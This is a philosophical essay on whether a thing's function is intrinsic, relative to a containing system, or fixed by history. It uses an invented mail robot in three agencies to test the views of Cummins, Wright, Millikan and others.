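# Whether a machine's function is relative to the wider system it serves

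## A robot in an agency and what is asked about its function

In philosophy, the function of a thing is what the thing is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and only the pumping is its function. People talk this way about organs and tools, and also about genes, committees and machines. (The functions of mathematics, which map one set onto another, share little with these beyond the word.)

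Philosophers dispute what makes a statement about function true. Some look to the thing itself, others to its history, and others to the part it plays in something larger. The history of the word favours the third view. Krohs (2023), in *Function*, traces the word to the medieval *functio*, the exercise of a public office, which always belongs to some community. The biological concept that emerged in the sixteenth century kept this link to a larger system, since the function of a wing or a heart is its role in the system above it.

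A *containing system* of a thing is a larger system in which it plays a part. A mail robot's containing systems include the mail room and the agency the mail room belongs to. The question is whether anything has a function independently of any particular containing system (a *function simpliciter*), or whether things have functions only relative to particular containing systems.

### One robot, three agencies

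In an invented example, a wheeled robot about as high as a desk carries sealed envelopes around an office building. Someone lays an envelope on its tray, a camera reads the room number on the label, and software plans a route on a stored map. The robot drives to the door, waits until somebody takes the envelope, and then returns to its dock. If a chair blocks the corridor, the software plans another route.

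Now suppose three copies of the robot, identical down to the scratches on the casing and the contents of memory, are in three buildings with the same floor plan.

- In a tax agency, the envelopes hold case files. Caseworkers get them within minutes instead of waiting for the afternoon trolley, and cases close sooner.
- An intelligence agency keeps a front office that poses as an import firm. Most of the envelopes there hold blank paper. People across the street watch the building, and a mail robot on its rounds helps to persuade them that the office is ordinary.
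- In a third building, security auditors have let the robot loose without telling the staff. They count how many employees challenge an unfamiliar machine at the door of a restricted room.

If asked what each robot is for, most people would presumably say that the tax agency's robot is a courier, the intelligence agency's is a decoy and the auditors' is a test. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an online essay, describes a similar case, in which a robot destroys blue objects. As far as an observer can tell, it could be a surgical device that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon that the Department of Homeland Security built against terrorists in blue uniforms.

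### Behaviour, capacity, use, function and goal

Both everyday and professional talk about function mix several notions. Vermaas, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, observes that engineers use several meanings of "function" side by side. *Characterizing functions based on phase- and evolution-oriented models* (Kitamura and Mizoguchi, 2013) cites an engineering definition from Umeda and colleagues, in which a function is a description of behaviour that people abstract in order to use it. This definition combines behaviour, use and function, which need to be kept separate when discussing the robots.

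*Behaviour* is everything the robot does. It rolls, hums, warms the corridor slightly, wears a track in the carpet and moves envelopes. All three copies behave alike, given the same labels and obstacles.

A *capacity* is something the robot would do under suitable conditions, whether or not they ever arise, such as carrying a sandwich or holding a fire door open. Some capacities depend on more than the machine itself. The robot has the capacity to reassure watchers only where there are watchers who expect ordinary offices to have mail robots, so a copy alone in a desert lacks it. In a note in *Teleology* (2024), a philosophical study of functions and goals, Tugby says more generally that many dispositions clearly belong to a thing in itself, but that it is far from clear that all of them do.

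*Use* is what somebody does with the robot on some occasion. A clerk who parks it against the fire door uses it as a doorstop, but few people would say that it has become one. Use can also differ from design and from benefit. Futility Closet's *Function Statements* (2014) reproduces a 1977 passage in which the philosopher Peter Achinstein imagines a chair that a craftsman designs as a throne. The king's guards use it to block a doorway, but they fail because visitors walk round it to admire it. The crowds it draws bring in money for the upkeep of the palace, which nobody intended. Achinstein then asks what the chair's function is, and the candidates are seating the king, blocking the doorway and raising funds.

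Calling something a *function* implies a standard that its bearer can fail to meet. A courier robot stuck in a lift with a flat battery delivers nothing, but its function is still to deliver, which is why its owner calls a technician. According to Krohs, an organ that does not fulfil its function keeps its status as a bearer of that function but fails to meet a norm. A robot that stops humming has not failed in this way, because humming is not its function. Tugby says any adequate theory must explain the differences between normal function and accident, and between malfunction and having no function. He also notes that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

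A *goal* is an outcome that a system steers towards, adjusting what it does when circumstances change. The robot has a goal in this thin sense, since it replans whenever a chair is in the way until it reaches the room on the label. It need not want anything; after his own reader, Tugby's first candidates for goal-directed systems are thermostats and plants. A robot's goal can differ from its function. All three agencies' robots steer towards the room on the label, but the decoy does not adjust what it does to influence the watchers' beliefs. If the watchers grow suspicious, it carries on as before, and the agency's staff change its rounds. So a machine can have a function in a larger system's pursuit of a goal that the machine itself does not pursue. Whether the goals of AI systems depend on context, as functions may, is a separate question.

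### The duplication argument

An *intrinsic fact* about a thing is one that would also be true of any exact physical duplicate, wherever the duplicate was. Facts about the robot's mass, wiring and stored code are intrinsic, but facts about its address, owner and past are not. The case of the three agencies supports a short argument.

1. The three robots are exact physical duplicates, so they share every intrinsic fact.
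2. The three robots have different functions: one is a courier, one a decoy and one a test.
3. If intrinsic facts fixed a thing's function, exact duplicates would always have the same function.
4. Therefore intrinsic facts do not fix a thing's function.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is true by stipulation. Real machines from one production line differ a little, but nobody thinks a difference as small as a scratch makes one a courier and another a decoy. Premise 3 only explains what "fix" means, so whether the argument is sound depends on premise 2.

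A published case gives some support to the view that a machine's function is relative to the system it serves. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes the coin acceptor of an American soft-drink machine. In the United States, accepting a quarter is correct and accepting a slug is an error. Somebody then ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which American mints struck from U.S. quarter stock, have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a quarter. In Panama, the balboa is the right coin and accepting a U.S. quarter is the error. Apart from its history, nothing about the device itself would distinguish it from one that the Panamanian government had ordered for its own coins.

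Two kinds of opponent would still reject premise 2. The first holds that a machine's function is fixed by its design. *Machine Intentions*, a paper on whether robots can act of their own accord, attributes to philosophical sceptics about AI the assumption that a robot's design specification completely determines its purpose and function. If one manufacturer built all three copies to one courier specification, then on this assumption all three are couriers, and two of the agencies merely use theirs for something else. A defender of the argument can change the example so that each agency commissions its own machine, and three teams that never meet arrive at the same design by coincidence, one of them under orders to build a decoy that passes for a courier. This opponent should then agree that the functions differ. But the changed example explains the difference by what the engineers set out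 to build, and no longer by what the robots do in their agencies today.

The other opponent thinks that function lies in the object. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a hammer that somebody starts to use as a doorstop. Steve thinks the hammer's function exists only relative to people's intentions. Ramana answers that the hammer has the function of pounding nails "for itself", and that it always had the doorstop function too. Applied to the robots, Ramana's position would be that every copy always has all three functions, and that the agencies differ only in which one they use. The functions would then be the same in every building, but the argument needs them to differ.

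### Three claims of different strength

The argument does not show that function is entirely relative, because three claims are at issue. Readers who accept the argument may still feel that it does.

- The *negative claim*: intrinsic facts about a thing do not fix its function.
- The *relational claim*: a thing's role in a present containing system fixes its function.
- The *no-privilege claim*: no containing system is the one that counts, so there is no function simpliciter.

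The relational claim implies the negative one, because a robot's place in an agency is not an intrinsic fact about it, but the converse does not hold. A genuine banknote and a forgery that matches it atom for atom have the same intrinsic properties. The genuine note is genuine because the mint printed it, whatever its present role, and it would still be genuine in a tin at the bottom of a lake. Function could likewise depend on history. The three robots now do different work for their agencies, but they may also differ in who ordered them, why, and what earlier machines had done to make the agency want another. The duplication argument shows that something outside the robot matters to its function, but leaves open what it is.

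Dennett's verdict on the coin acceptor illustrates the gap. He sides with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that functions come from selection. If the holder of the Panamanian soft-drink franchise chose the device because it could detect balboas, the first balboa it accepts counts as a correct detection. If the device reached Panama by mistake, the first coin means nothing, although the device may acquire the new function as soon as someone notices that it is useful and starts using it for that purpose. In both cases, the same machine sits in the same Panamanian drinks cabinet. A defender of the relational claim would need a case in which two robots share their whole history and differ only in present role, and a convincing verdict that their functions differ.

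Even if someone supplies it, the no-privilege claim still does not follow. The decoy belongs to more than one system. It is a decoy in the agency's cover operation, but a few of its envelopes carry real notes between front-office staff, so it is also a courier in the office's internal mail. One could hold that the smallest of these systems counts, or the largest, or the one whose purposes the others serve. Someone who holds such a view accepts the relational claim and still keeps a function simpliciter, namely the function in the system that counts. Ruling this out requires an argument that every such choice is arbitrary. The case of the three agencies cannot provide one, because it introduces each robot with a single agency, which encourages readers to treat that agency as the one that matters.

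### Relative and subjective

A property can be relative without being a matter of opinion. For example, a robot with a mass of 40 kilograms weighs about 390 newtons on Earth and about 65 on the Moon, because weight is mass multiplied by the local strength of gravity. The robot has no weight apart from some gravitational field, but anyone who says that it weighs 390 newtons on the Moon is wrong.

Functions could be relative in this harmless way. If the tax agency removes its robot and cases take longer to close, the robot was contributing to the speed of casework, whatever anyone there believed about it. At the front office, the watchers think the robot is only a courier. They are wrong, and the whole operation depends on their being wrong, which would be impossible if onlookers' opinions determined the robot's function. Even if a theory lets intentions determine function, the director's plan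 to use the robot as cover is a fact about the director, and other people can be mistaken about it.

Function may still depend on opinion, or at least on choice, because someone decides which system to analyse and which of its capacities to explain. The philosopher Robert Cummins defines a function as a part's contribution to a capacity of a containing system, and Krohs reads him as holding that functions depend on our analyses of the world. Amundson and Lauder, whom Krohs also discusses, keep the reference to a system but maintain that organisms have their capacities whether or not anybody analyses them. So two people can agree that function is relative to a system and disagree about whether it exists independently of our analysis.

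"The robot is a courier" and "the robot is a decoy" can both be true of the robot in the front office, since the first can describe its function in the internal mail and the second its function in the cover operation. They look like rival descriptions because neither sentence mentions a system. Both use the form "has function F", a *one-place predicate*, which has one blank, for the name of a thing. "Has function F in S" is a *two-place predicate*, with a second blank for the system.

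When a speaker holds the system constant, a two-place predicate yields a one-place predicate. If everyone in the tax agency takes the agency for granted, "it's a courier" is short for "it's a courier here" and needs no correction. A commenter on the Ramana and colleagues dialogue calls this *currying*, after the programmers' term for filling one slot of an operation in advance. The commenter warns that people get confused when they feel that the shortened concept obviously exists and then, on reflection, deny that building concepts this way is legitimate.

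In these terms, the no-privilege claim is that no single system belongs in the blank every time a speaker leaves it empty. Reading the short form as "has function F in some system or other" would not help, since almost everything would then have almost every function. Krohs recalls Voltaire's joke that noses exist for wearing spectacles, and the nose does hold the glasses up in a system of nose, ears and lenses. A theory based on history does not need the second blank. On such a theory, "has function F" can remain a one-place predicate whose truth depends on the past, like "is genuine" applied to a banknote.

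### Where the main views stand

Krohs sorts most current accounts of function by whether they appeal to causal history, to the analysis of systems, or to how a living thing maintains itself. Tugby defends another account, based on goals. The design view and the view that function lies in the object bring the number of positions to six.

| What fixes a thing's function | Negative claim | Relational claim | No-privilege claim |
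|---|---|---|---|
| The arrangement of the thing itself | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| What its designer meant it for | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The effect for which selection or copying preserved its predecessors | Accepts | Rejects: past selection counts, not present role | Rejects |
| Its contribution to a capacity of a containing system (Cummins) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Its contribution to a system whose parts keep the system, and so themselves, in existence | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects: the self-maintaining system counts |
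| Its contribution to the goal of a system | Accepts | Accepts | Leaves open: only systems with goals count, but a thing may belong to several |

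## Function as a part's contribution to a containing system

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the standard defence of the relational claim that a thing's role in the system that currently contains it fixes its function. He reaches this view by criticising two earlier philosophers of science, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel.

### Why a part is there and what it does there

Cummins finds two assumptions in Hempel and Nagel, and in almost everyone who had written about functions since.

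- The *presence assumption*: scientists say what a part's function is in order to explain why the part is there.
- The *contribution assumption*: a part performs its function by having effects on a containing system, and these effects help the system to do something or to stay in some condition.

He rejects the presence assumption and keeps a revised form of the contribution assumption.

Hempel and Nagel held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and other facts. Someone might try to explain in this way why an animal has a heart, starting from the fact that its blood circulates. The deduction needs the premise that only a heart can circulate blood, which is false because surgeons can keep blood moving with artificial pumps. It is true that a heart is enough for circulation, but the conclusion does not follow from that premise, since something else might be moving the blood.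 Nagel, whose example was chlorophyll, answered that as far as anyone knows green plants cannot photosynthesise without it. Cummins replies that this answer fails for kidneys, because the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, yet a healthy right kidney could do this alone.

His deeper objection is that even a valid deduction would not explain the heart's presence. One can calculate a building's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the building is that tall. Similarly, a heart has to exist before it can pump, so its pumping cannot have caused it to be there.

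Cummins makes an exception for artifacts. The gnomon of a sundial (the upright piece that casts the shadow) is there because somebody believed it would show the time. Similarly, the mail robot is in the tax agency because a manager believed it would speed up casework. That belief would explain the robot's presence even if it were false. Suppose instead that the gnomon is a block that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Cummins thinks showing the time is still its function, although nobody put it there for that.

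Natural selection seems to do for organs what the manager's belief does for the robot. Cummins answers with the contractile vacuole, a small sac in some single-celled organisms. In fresh water, these cells take in water by osmosis, and the vacuole expels it before they burst. Some marine species also have the vacuole, although their problem is losing water. Cummins says that the vacuole is almost certainly present for the same reason in both groups, but that its function differs. If he is right, this is close to what a defender of the relational claim needs, because the vacuoles share a history but differ in both present role and function.

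McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, defends a role for history. The pumping of earlier hearts helped their owners survive, which is part of why animals have hearts today, even though no heart's pumping caused that same heart to exist. McClamrock seems right about this, and his point also weakens the example of the vacuole, because species that live in different waters have faced different selection and so do not share their whole history. But he agrees with Cummins that the main purpose of functional analysis is to explain what a whole system can do, and Cummins's account needs only that claim.

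### The definition

Cummins distinguishes two ways of explaining why something has a capacity. One is to bring the capacity under a general law. For example, a cork rises in water because it is less dense than water, and Archimedes' principle implies that anything less dense will rise. The other, which he calls the *analytical strategy*, is to break the capacity down into simpler capacities and show how they combine.

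His example of the analytical strategy is an assembly line. Each worker or machine on the line can do one task, and together they make the finished product by doing these tasks in the right order. A worker can also whistle and tell jokes, but his function on the line is whichever of his capacities helps explain the line's output.

In slightly simplified form, Cummins's definition is as follows. The function of *x* in *S* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis *A* of *S*'s capacity *C*, if and only if:

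1. *x* is able to do *F* in *S*; and
2. *A* is a good explanation of how *S* has capacity *C*, and *x*'s ability to do *F* in *S* is part of that explanation.

Here *x* is the part, which can be an organ, a person or a machine, and *S* is the containing system. *C* is what the whole system can do, and *F* is what the part does to contribute to it. *A* is the explanation of what the parts can do and how they work together, in enough detail to be drawn as a flow chart. If *A* is wrong about how the system works, it does not give *x* a function.

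Condition 1 includes "in *S*" because a part may have an ability only in the right surroundings. For example, the robot can reassure watchers only where there are watchers. The condition also implies that a part that can no longer do *F* has lost the function, which makes malfunction hard to account for.

The definition does not mention designers, owners or the past. Cummins grants that people often identify a thing's function with what someone designed it to do or regularly uses it for. He sets this aside because scientists mostly give functional analyses of things like brains and societies, which have no designer. Archaeologists cannot ask the designers of the devices they dig up. In social institutions and complex computers, what a part does may differ from what anyone intended. In all these cases, researchers find out what a part does by studying the system around it, and they call that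 its function. This is perhaps the best argument for the relational claim, since it relies on what scientists do rather than on intuitions about an invented robot, as the duplication argument does.

### The robot in each agency

Let *S* be the tax agency and *C* its capacity to close a case within two weeks. An analysis might run as follows.

1. Registry staff open the post and put together a file.
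2. The robot carries the file to the caseworker whose room number is on the label.
3. The caseworker assesses the tax and writes a decision.
4. The robot carries the file to a supervisor, who signs the decision.
5. The dispatch desk posts it.

Nobody in the building closes a case alone. Steps 2 and 4 rely on the robot's ability to carry an envelope to the right room, so carrying envelopes to the right room is its function relative to this analysis.

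For the intelligence agency, *S* is the cover operation, and *C* is its capacity to pass for an import firm. People watching from across the street expect such a firm to have a sign on the door, vans at the loading bay, staff who arrive at nine, and post moving around the building. The robot meets the last expectation by passing the windows several times a day, while the officers do their real work in rooms without windows. This analysis relies on the robot's ability to look like a mail robot on its rounds, not on its ability to deliver mail. If its map were wrong and it took every envelope to the wrong door, the watchers would not notice, and the office would pass for an import firm as well as before. The same fault would stop the tax agency's casework.

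In the third building, *S* consists of the auditors, the robot, the staff and a restricted door, and *C* is the capacity to measure how often staff challenge strangers. The robot waits at the door while a hidden auditor records whether each passing employee challenges it. After fifty employees, the auditors calculate the percentage who did. The robot's function here is to confront people with a machine they do not recognise. After a week of office gossip, staff will recognise it, so it will no longer be able to do this and, by condition 1, will have lost its function, though nothing inside it has changed.

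Most people would agree with these verdicts about the three robots, and an investigator could check them by removing each robot. But in each case, the role the analysis identifies is also the reason somebody put the robot there, so the examples of the three agencies cannot be used to separate a robot's role from its owners' purpose.

### Relative to a capacity as well as a system

On Cummins's definition, a part's function is relative both to a containing system and to the capacity of that system being explained. If an assembly line makes several products, a task that contributes nothing to one product may still be a worker's function with respect to another. Similarly, the tax agency needs to close cases, but it also needs to know where every file is. If the robot stores each label it reads and the time someone took the envelope, its function with respect to tracing files is to record deliveries.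 It would have this function even if it were slower than the afternoon trolley and contributed nothing to closing cases.

So "has function F in S" still needs a third blank for the capacity. Strictly, it also needs a fourth for the analysis, because analyses of the same capacity can differ in detail. A coarse analysis of casework lists the robot, while a finer one lists its camera, map and motors, which then have functions too.

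Speakers usually leave the system, the capacity and the analysis unstated. Cummins thinks this is why "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true and "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds false. Most people know roughly how blood circulates, but hardly anyone has in mind an analysis in which the heart's noise contributes to a capacity. He thinks "noise-maker" would no longer sound odd if psychologists explained some mental disposition by the heart's steady thump.

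Engineers also have to choose among functions. In *The proliferation of functions*, Crilly (2014) points out that an engineer who says a system's function is to play a certain role has selected one of the many roles the system plays, and one of the many systems that must work for that role to be played. Crilly diagrams these alternatives as multiple systems playing multiple roles in multiple *supersystems*, or containing systems.

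The robot in the front office might have all of the following functions on the same morning.

| Containing system | Capacity to explain | The robot's function |
|---|---|---|
| The office's internal mail | Getting notes to colleagues | Carrying the notes |
| The cover operation | Passing for an import firm | Passing the windows on its rounds |
| The manufacturer's testing programme | Finding faults in the route software | Recording failed routes |
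| The watchers' surveillance | Telling when the officers are away | Staying in its dock on those days |

The robot cannot deliver a note upstairs without a lift, a charged battery, a clerk who writes a legible label and someone to take the envelope. One could equally say that the lift's function is to get the mail upstairs, or that delivery is the function of the robot, the lift and the clerks together.

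Crilly's argument supports the claim that a machine's function is relative to the wider system it serves, but it does not establish that no single function is privileged. It shows that engineers select one function from many, and someone could still hold that one selection is correct.

### Heart sounds, clouds and lost files

A common objection to Cummins is that his account allows too many functions, a problem critics call *promiscuity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives an example from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. It seems odd to say that the dirt has a function. Millikan objects that hearts make a thumping noise that doctors can listen to, but biologists do not count this among the heart's functions. On Cummins's account, clouds also have a function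 in the water cycle because they carry water inland from the sea.

Some critics overstate the objection that the causal-role account counts too many effects as functions. Dong and Piccinini claim in *Rethinking Biological Functions* that the account treats every causal role as a function, so that neurons have the function of producing heat as well as transmitting signals. On Cummins's definition, producing heat is a function of neurons only relative to an analysis of some capacity that the heat helps to explain, such as the body's capacity to stay warm. This restriction does not fully answer the objection, because one can find such a capacity for almost any effect. Cummins himself uses this point against Hempel and Nagel when he remarks that the heart keeps the circulatory system from being quiet and that the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis.

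He himself replies that not every analysis is worth making. He says an analysis is interesting roughly to the extent that it meets three conditions.

- The parts' capacities are less sophisticated than the capacity of the whole.
- They are different in type from it.
- The parts work together in a complex way.

He tests the conditions on the noise of the circulatory system. Each part makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a general throb, and the heart's changing rate explains the throb's changing tempo. This account is presumably true, but it only explains a noise by smaller noises, and the parts' organisation adds almost nothing to the explanation. There is therefore little point in saying that the heart's function is to throb.

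This answers that case well, but the conditions also allow others that critics find just as odd. One is the heart's noise in medical diagnosis, and Cummins mentions in a footnote that Frankfurt and Poole had pointed out its usefulness. A heart valve closes with a thump, the stethoscope carries the sound, and the doctor compares it with the sounds of healthy hearts and concludes that the valve leaks. Thumping is much simpler than diagnosing and quite different from it, and the steps have to come in the right order, so the heart's noise has a function in the system of patient, stethoscope and doctor. This seems harmless, since doctors do rely on the noise, and making it is not the heart's function in the circulatory system.

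Clouds meet the conditions too. The sun evaporates sea water, the vapour rises and condenses, wind carries the clouds inland, rain falls, and rivers return the water to the sea. None of these processes is like the whole cycle, and together they supply a continent with fresh water.

A case from the tax agency is harder to accept. Suppose that the agency loses forty files a year and an inspector wants to know how. A clerk writes a 1 that looks like a 7. The camera reads 7, the robot takes the file to the wrong floor, and a temporary worker there puts it in a tray that nobody empties. This analysis explains a complex capacity by simple and dissimilar ones, and it is what the inspector should report. Relative to this analysis, the robot's function is to take misread files to the wrong floor, though nobody would say that the robot is for that.

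According to the encyclopedia, Cummins holds that no objective line separates genuine functions from other effects, and that the distinction depends on researchers' interests. In the 1975 article, though, Cummins writes that he cannot take seriously the idea that all such distinctions are arbitrary. In his view, talk of functions makes less sense as the organisation of the parts matters less, with no sharp cut-off. But lost files and clouds both score high on this scale, so they are not borderline cases.

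### Adding organisation

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, thinks the three conditions describe symptoms of an interesting analysis without saying what makes it interesting. He also notes that Cummins never explains what "different in type" and "less sophisticated" mean. Craver proposes restricting containing systems to *mechanisms*, which are collections of things whose activities together regularly bring about a change from a starting state to a finishing state.

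Craver explains a mechanism's organisation by contrasting it with a mere sum of parts. He draws on the philosopher William Wimsatt's four signs that a property of a whole is just the sum of properties of its parts. The property stays the same when someone swaps or rearranges the parts, and it survives taking them apart and putting them back together. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount, and the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it. Craver's example is the volume of a glass of gin, which stays the same however one stirs it. In the circulatory system, by contrast, the kinds of parts and their arrangement matter. A kidney cannot do a heart's job, the vessels have to join in the right places, and the blood has to pass through the lungs before it goes to the rest of the body.

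This improves on Cummins's conditions because one can test for it by swapping or removing parts. The heat from the tax agency's machines is like the gin. Swapping machines between floors doesn't change the total, and removing one reduces it only a little. So a robot's warmth has no function with respect to the total. The throb of the circulation is presumably close to a sum as well, which explains why Cummins found that analysis dull.

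But Craver's restriction does not exclude clouds or lost files. Both cases are regular sequences in which order and place matter, so they are mechanisms in his sense. The rain would fall at sea if the wind blew the other way, and no file would go astray if the camera read the label before the clerk wrote on it. The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies adds a different restriction, to components of hierarchically organised systems, but this does not exclude the lost files either, because they get lost inside an agency that is organised hierarchically.

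Mechanisms also may not provide a test that is independent of the observer. Craver's later chapter *Functions and Mechanisms* is subtitled "A Perspectivalist View". Perspectivalism is the view that a part's function depends on the perspective from which someone describes the system. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism, because scientists use functions to decide what belongs to a mechanism. If so, nobody can settle a dispute about a robot's function by first identifying, independently of anyone's interests, which mechanism it belongs to.

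Requiring organisation therefore excludes mere sums, but does not distinguish what a thing does in a system from what it is for. Cummins's definition treats "x functions as a pump" and "the function of x is to pump" as interchangeable. This works for the heart, but dirt can function as a valve, and the robot can function as a link in the loss of a file, though neither is for that. Someone who accepts the definition can allow such functions and add that most are not worth mentioning. But then having a function no longer implies a standard that a thing can fail to meet. If the robot took a misread file to the right floor by luck, it would not help lose the file, but the inspector would not complain that it had failed.

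### Adding a goal

A more natural way to exclude clouds and lost files is to require that the containing system have a goal, as Nagel did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took a part's function to be relative to a goal state of the larger system, such as an organism's survival, but did not require the system to be conscious. The tax agency has a goal in this thin sense, since managers move staff around when cases pile up until the backlog shrinks. Nobody at the agency aims to lose forty files a year, and when someone discovers a lost file, they try to prevent the next loss. Similarly, the water cycle does not adjust itself to keep rain falling on any particular continent. *Goal-contribution accounts* therefore exclude both cases, as expected.

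Cummins objected to Nagel's version. Suppose that flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because food was plentiful and they had no predators. He thinks biologists would still say that enabling flight is a function of the wings, and would still want to know how wings do it. A goal theorist could reply that biologists would then be explaining how wings work without claiming that they were still for flying. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "function".

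Later versions differ over whose goals count. Christopher Boorse's 1977 account tied functions to goal-directed systems. Dong and Piccinini object that goal-directedness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for having functions. They define a biological function as a trait type's regular contribution to the goals of organisms, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Requiring the contribution to be regular excludes flukes, so if a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office, headaches do not acquire the function of saving people from bombs.

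In the blog post *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini corrects an earlier version of this account, which he had developed with Justin Garson and Corey Maley. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma had pointed out that a full stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. In both cases the stomach contributes nothing to the organism's goals, but only the poisoned stomach has something wrong with it. Piccinini answers that the body has limited resources and diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles during exercise. A stomach that is idle because of such a trade-off is not malfunctioning. The standard for a part therefore depends on everything else the whole system has to do. The tax agency's robot could be in a similar position. If the building has one lift and visitors in wheelchairs get it first, a robot that waits its turn is working properly,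 but one stopped by a jammed wheel is not.

Goal-contribution accounts do not clearly exclude the heart's noise as a function, since doctors regularly use it to find disease, which helps people survive. And although Piccinini says the account covers artifacts as well as organisms, the four biological goals fit hearts better than mail robots. A robot that takes a tax file upstairs does not obviously help anyone survive, develop or reproduce, so a defender would have to say it serves the fourth goal, helping others, or count further goals that people have.

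Rubner's *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) offers a related proposal that requires regularity but not a goal. On this proposal, a function of an item is roughly a typical way in which items of its type contribute to some ability of a containing system. Taking files to the wrong floor is not a function of mail robots, because it is not typical of them. But deceiving people across the street is not typical of mail robots either, so if the decoy belongs to the type "mail robot", it seems to lose its function as a decoy. It can keep that function only if it belongs to some narrower type, such as "robots in front offices", and then the answer depends on the choice of type.

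Even if the definition of function includes goals, the same robot can contribute to the goals of several systems. The front office wants its notes delivered, and the intelligence agency wants to maintain its cover. The watchers want to find out when the officers are away, and the robot regularly helps them by staying in its dock on those days. Most people would deny that helping the watchers is one of its functions.

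Cummins does not define what makes something part of a containing system, and his account needs a definition to settle whether the robot has a function in the watchers' surveillance. The obvious way to deny that it does is to say that the robot is part of the agency and not part of the surveillance. If regular contribution is enough to make something a part, the robot is part of the surveillance, just as the patient's heart is part of the system of patient, stethoscope and doctor. If the robot belongs to the agency because the agency bought it and put it to work, its function depends partly on how it came to be there.

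## Function as fixed by selection, design and use

Suppose the tax agency sells its robot to a dealer, who keeps it in a warehouse for a year. The robot contributes to no agency's work there, so on Cummins's definition it no longer has the function of carrying mail. Yet the dealer lists it as a mail robot, and a customer who finds it cannot carry an envelope will want a refund. People hold it to this standard because of its past, not its surroundings in the warehouse. Engineers designed it to carry mail, the factory built it because earlier robots of the same model had carried mail well, and the agency bought it to carry files. Moving or storing the robot does not change these facts, so if they fix its function, it keeps that function in the warehouse.

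This is perhaps the best argument for accepting the negative claim while rejecting the relational one, since the robot's past is neither an intrinsic fact about it nor its present role. The view also excludes effects that Cummins's definition counts as functions. Nobody made clouds because they carry water inland, and no agency bought a robot because it takes misread files to the wrong floor. The decoy regularly helps the watchers across the street, but that is not why it is in the building.

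### Wright's two conditions

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when:

1. X is there because it does Z; and
2. Z results from X's being there.

The tax agency's robot is there because it carries files, and it carries files as a result of being there. It also hums as a result of being there, but it is not there because it hums. Condition 2 is needed because some facts explain why a thing is there without resulting from its being there. If the agency keeps the robot in the only room with a wide enough door, the robot is there because it fits through the door, but it would fit through that door wherever it was.

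Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that much of the later work refines Wright's idea, although several of the philosophers involved deny this. The word "because" in condition 1 needed refining since, as Cummins objected, a heart's own pumping cannot have put it there. One could read the condition to mean that things like X did Z in the past, but Wright rejected this reading. Millikan (1989) complains in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that Wright never explains how a truth about what X does now could cause X to be there now.

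*"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation on explanation in biology and anthropology, uses selection to link an item's consequences to its presence. A consequence helps to explain why an item is present if the item was selected over alternatives because it has that consequence. For example, the manager may have compared the robot with a second trolley and a set of pneumatic tubes, and chosen the robot because it was faster.

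Without such a restriction, Wright's conditions allow strange functions. Suppose a robot breaks down in a workshop doorway, and the technician cannot get in to fetch the tools for moving it. The robot is still there because it blocks the doorway, and it blocks the doorway as a result of being there. By Wright's conditions, its function is to block the doorway. Christopher Boorse published a counterexample of this kind in 1976, in which gas from a leaking hose knocks out the scientist who would have mended the leak.

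The word "there" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a thing's existence or its position, and these can have different explanations. McClamrock discusses a hollow in a rock that holds holy water. A glacier made the hollow, so holding holy water does not explain why the hollow exists, but it does explain why the rock has a place in the ritual. Similarly, the function of a carburettor screw explains why the screw is in the carburettor, but not why its manufacturer cut a certain number of threads per inch. The distinction matters for a robot that one organisation makes and another uses.

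### Proper functions

Millikan replaces Wright's "because" with a history of copying and production. Her full definition takes up two chapters of a 1984 book, but she gives a rough version. An item has F as a *proper function* if it meets one of two conditions:

- **Reproduction.** The item is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the features it copies from them, and it exists because they did F.
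- **Derivation.** The item is the product of something that had F as its own proper function, and that normally gets F done by producing items of this kind.

A heart meets the condition of reproduction, since animals have hearts today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. The thousandth robot of a successful model meets it too, since the factory keeps building the model because earlier robots carried mail. The thousandth robot hums as the earlier ones did, but their humming is not why the factory built it.

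The first robot of the model has no predecessors to copy, so Millikan derives its function from its maker's intention. She holds that an intention has a proper function of its own, which is to bring about what the person intends. If an engineer builds a prototype to carry mail, carrying mail is the prototype's derived function, even if the prototype never leaves the bench. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin, who says that the brake he has made for a train is a very good brake but has not worked yet. The joke is that he calls it good before it has worked, but nobody objects to his calling it a brake.

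She supports the theory by arguing that things belong to categories such as "can opener", "kidney" and "mating display" because of their history. This allows a broken item to keep its function. Resemblance does not settle an item's category, because a piece of driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar, while a can opener that works on a new principle may look like no earlier can opener. Typical performance does not settle it either, because a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. This counts against Rubner's proposal that a function is a typical contribution of items of a type.

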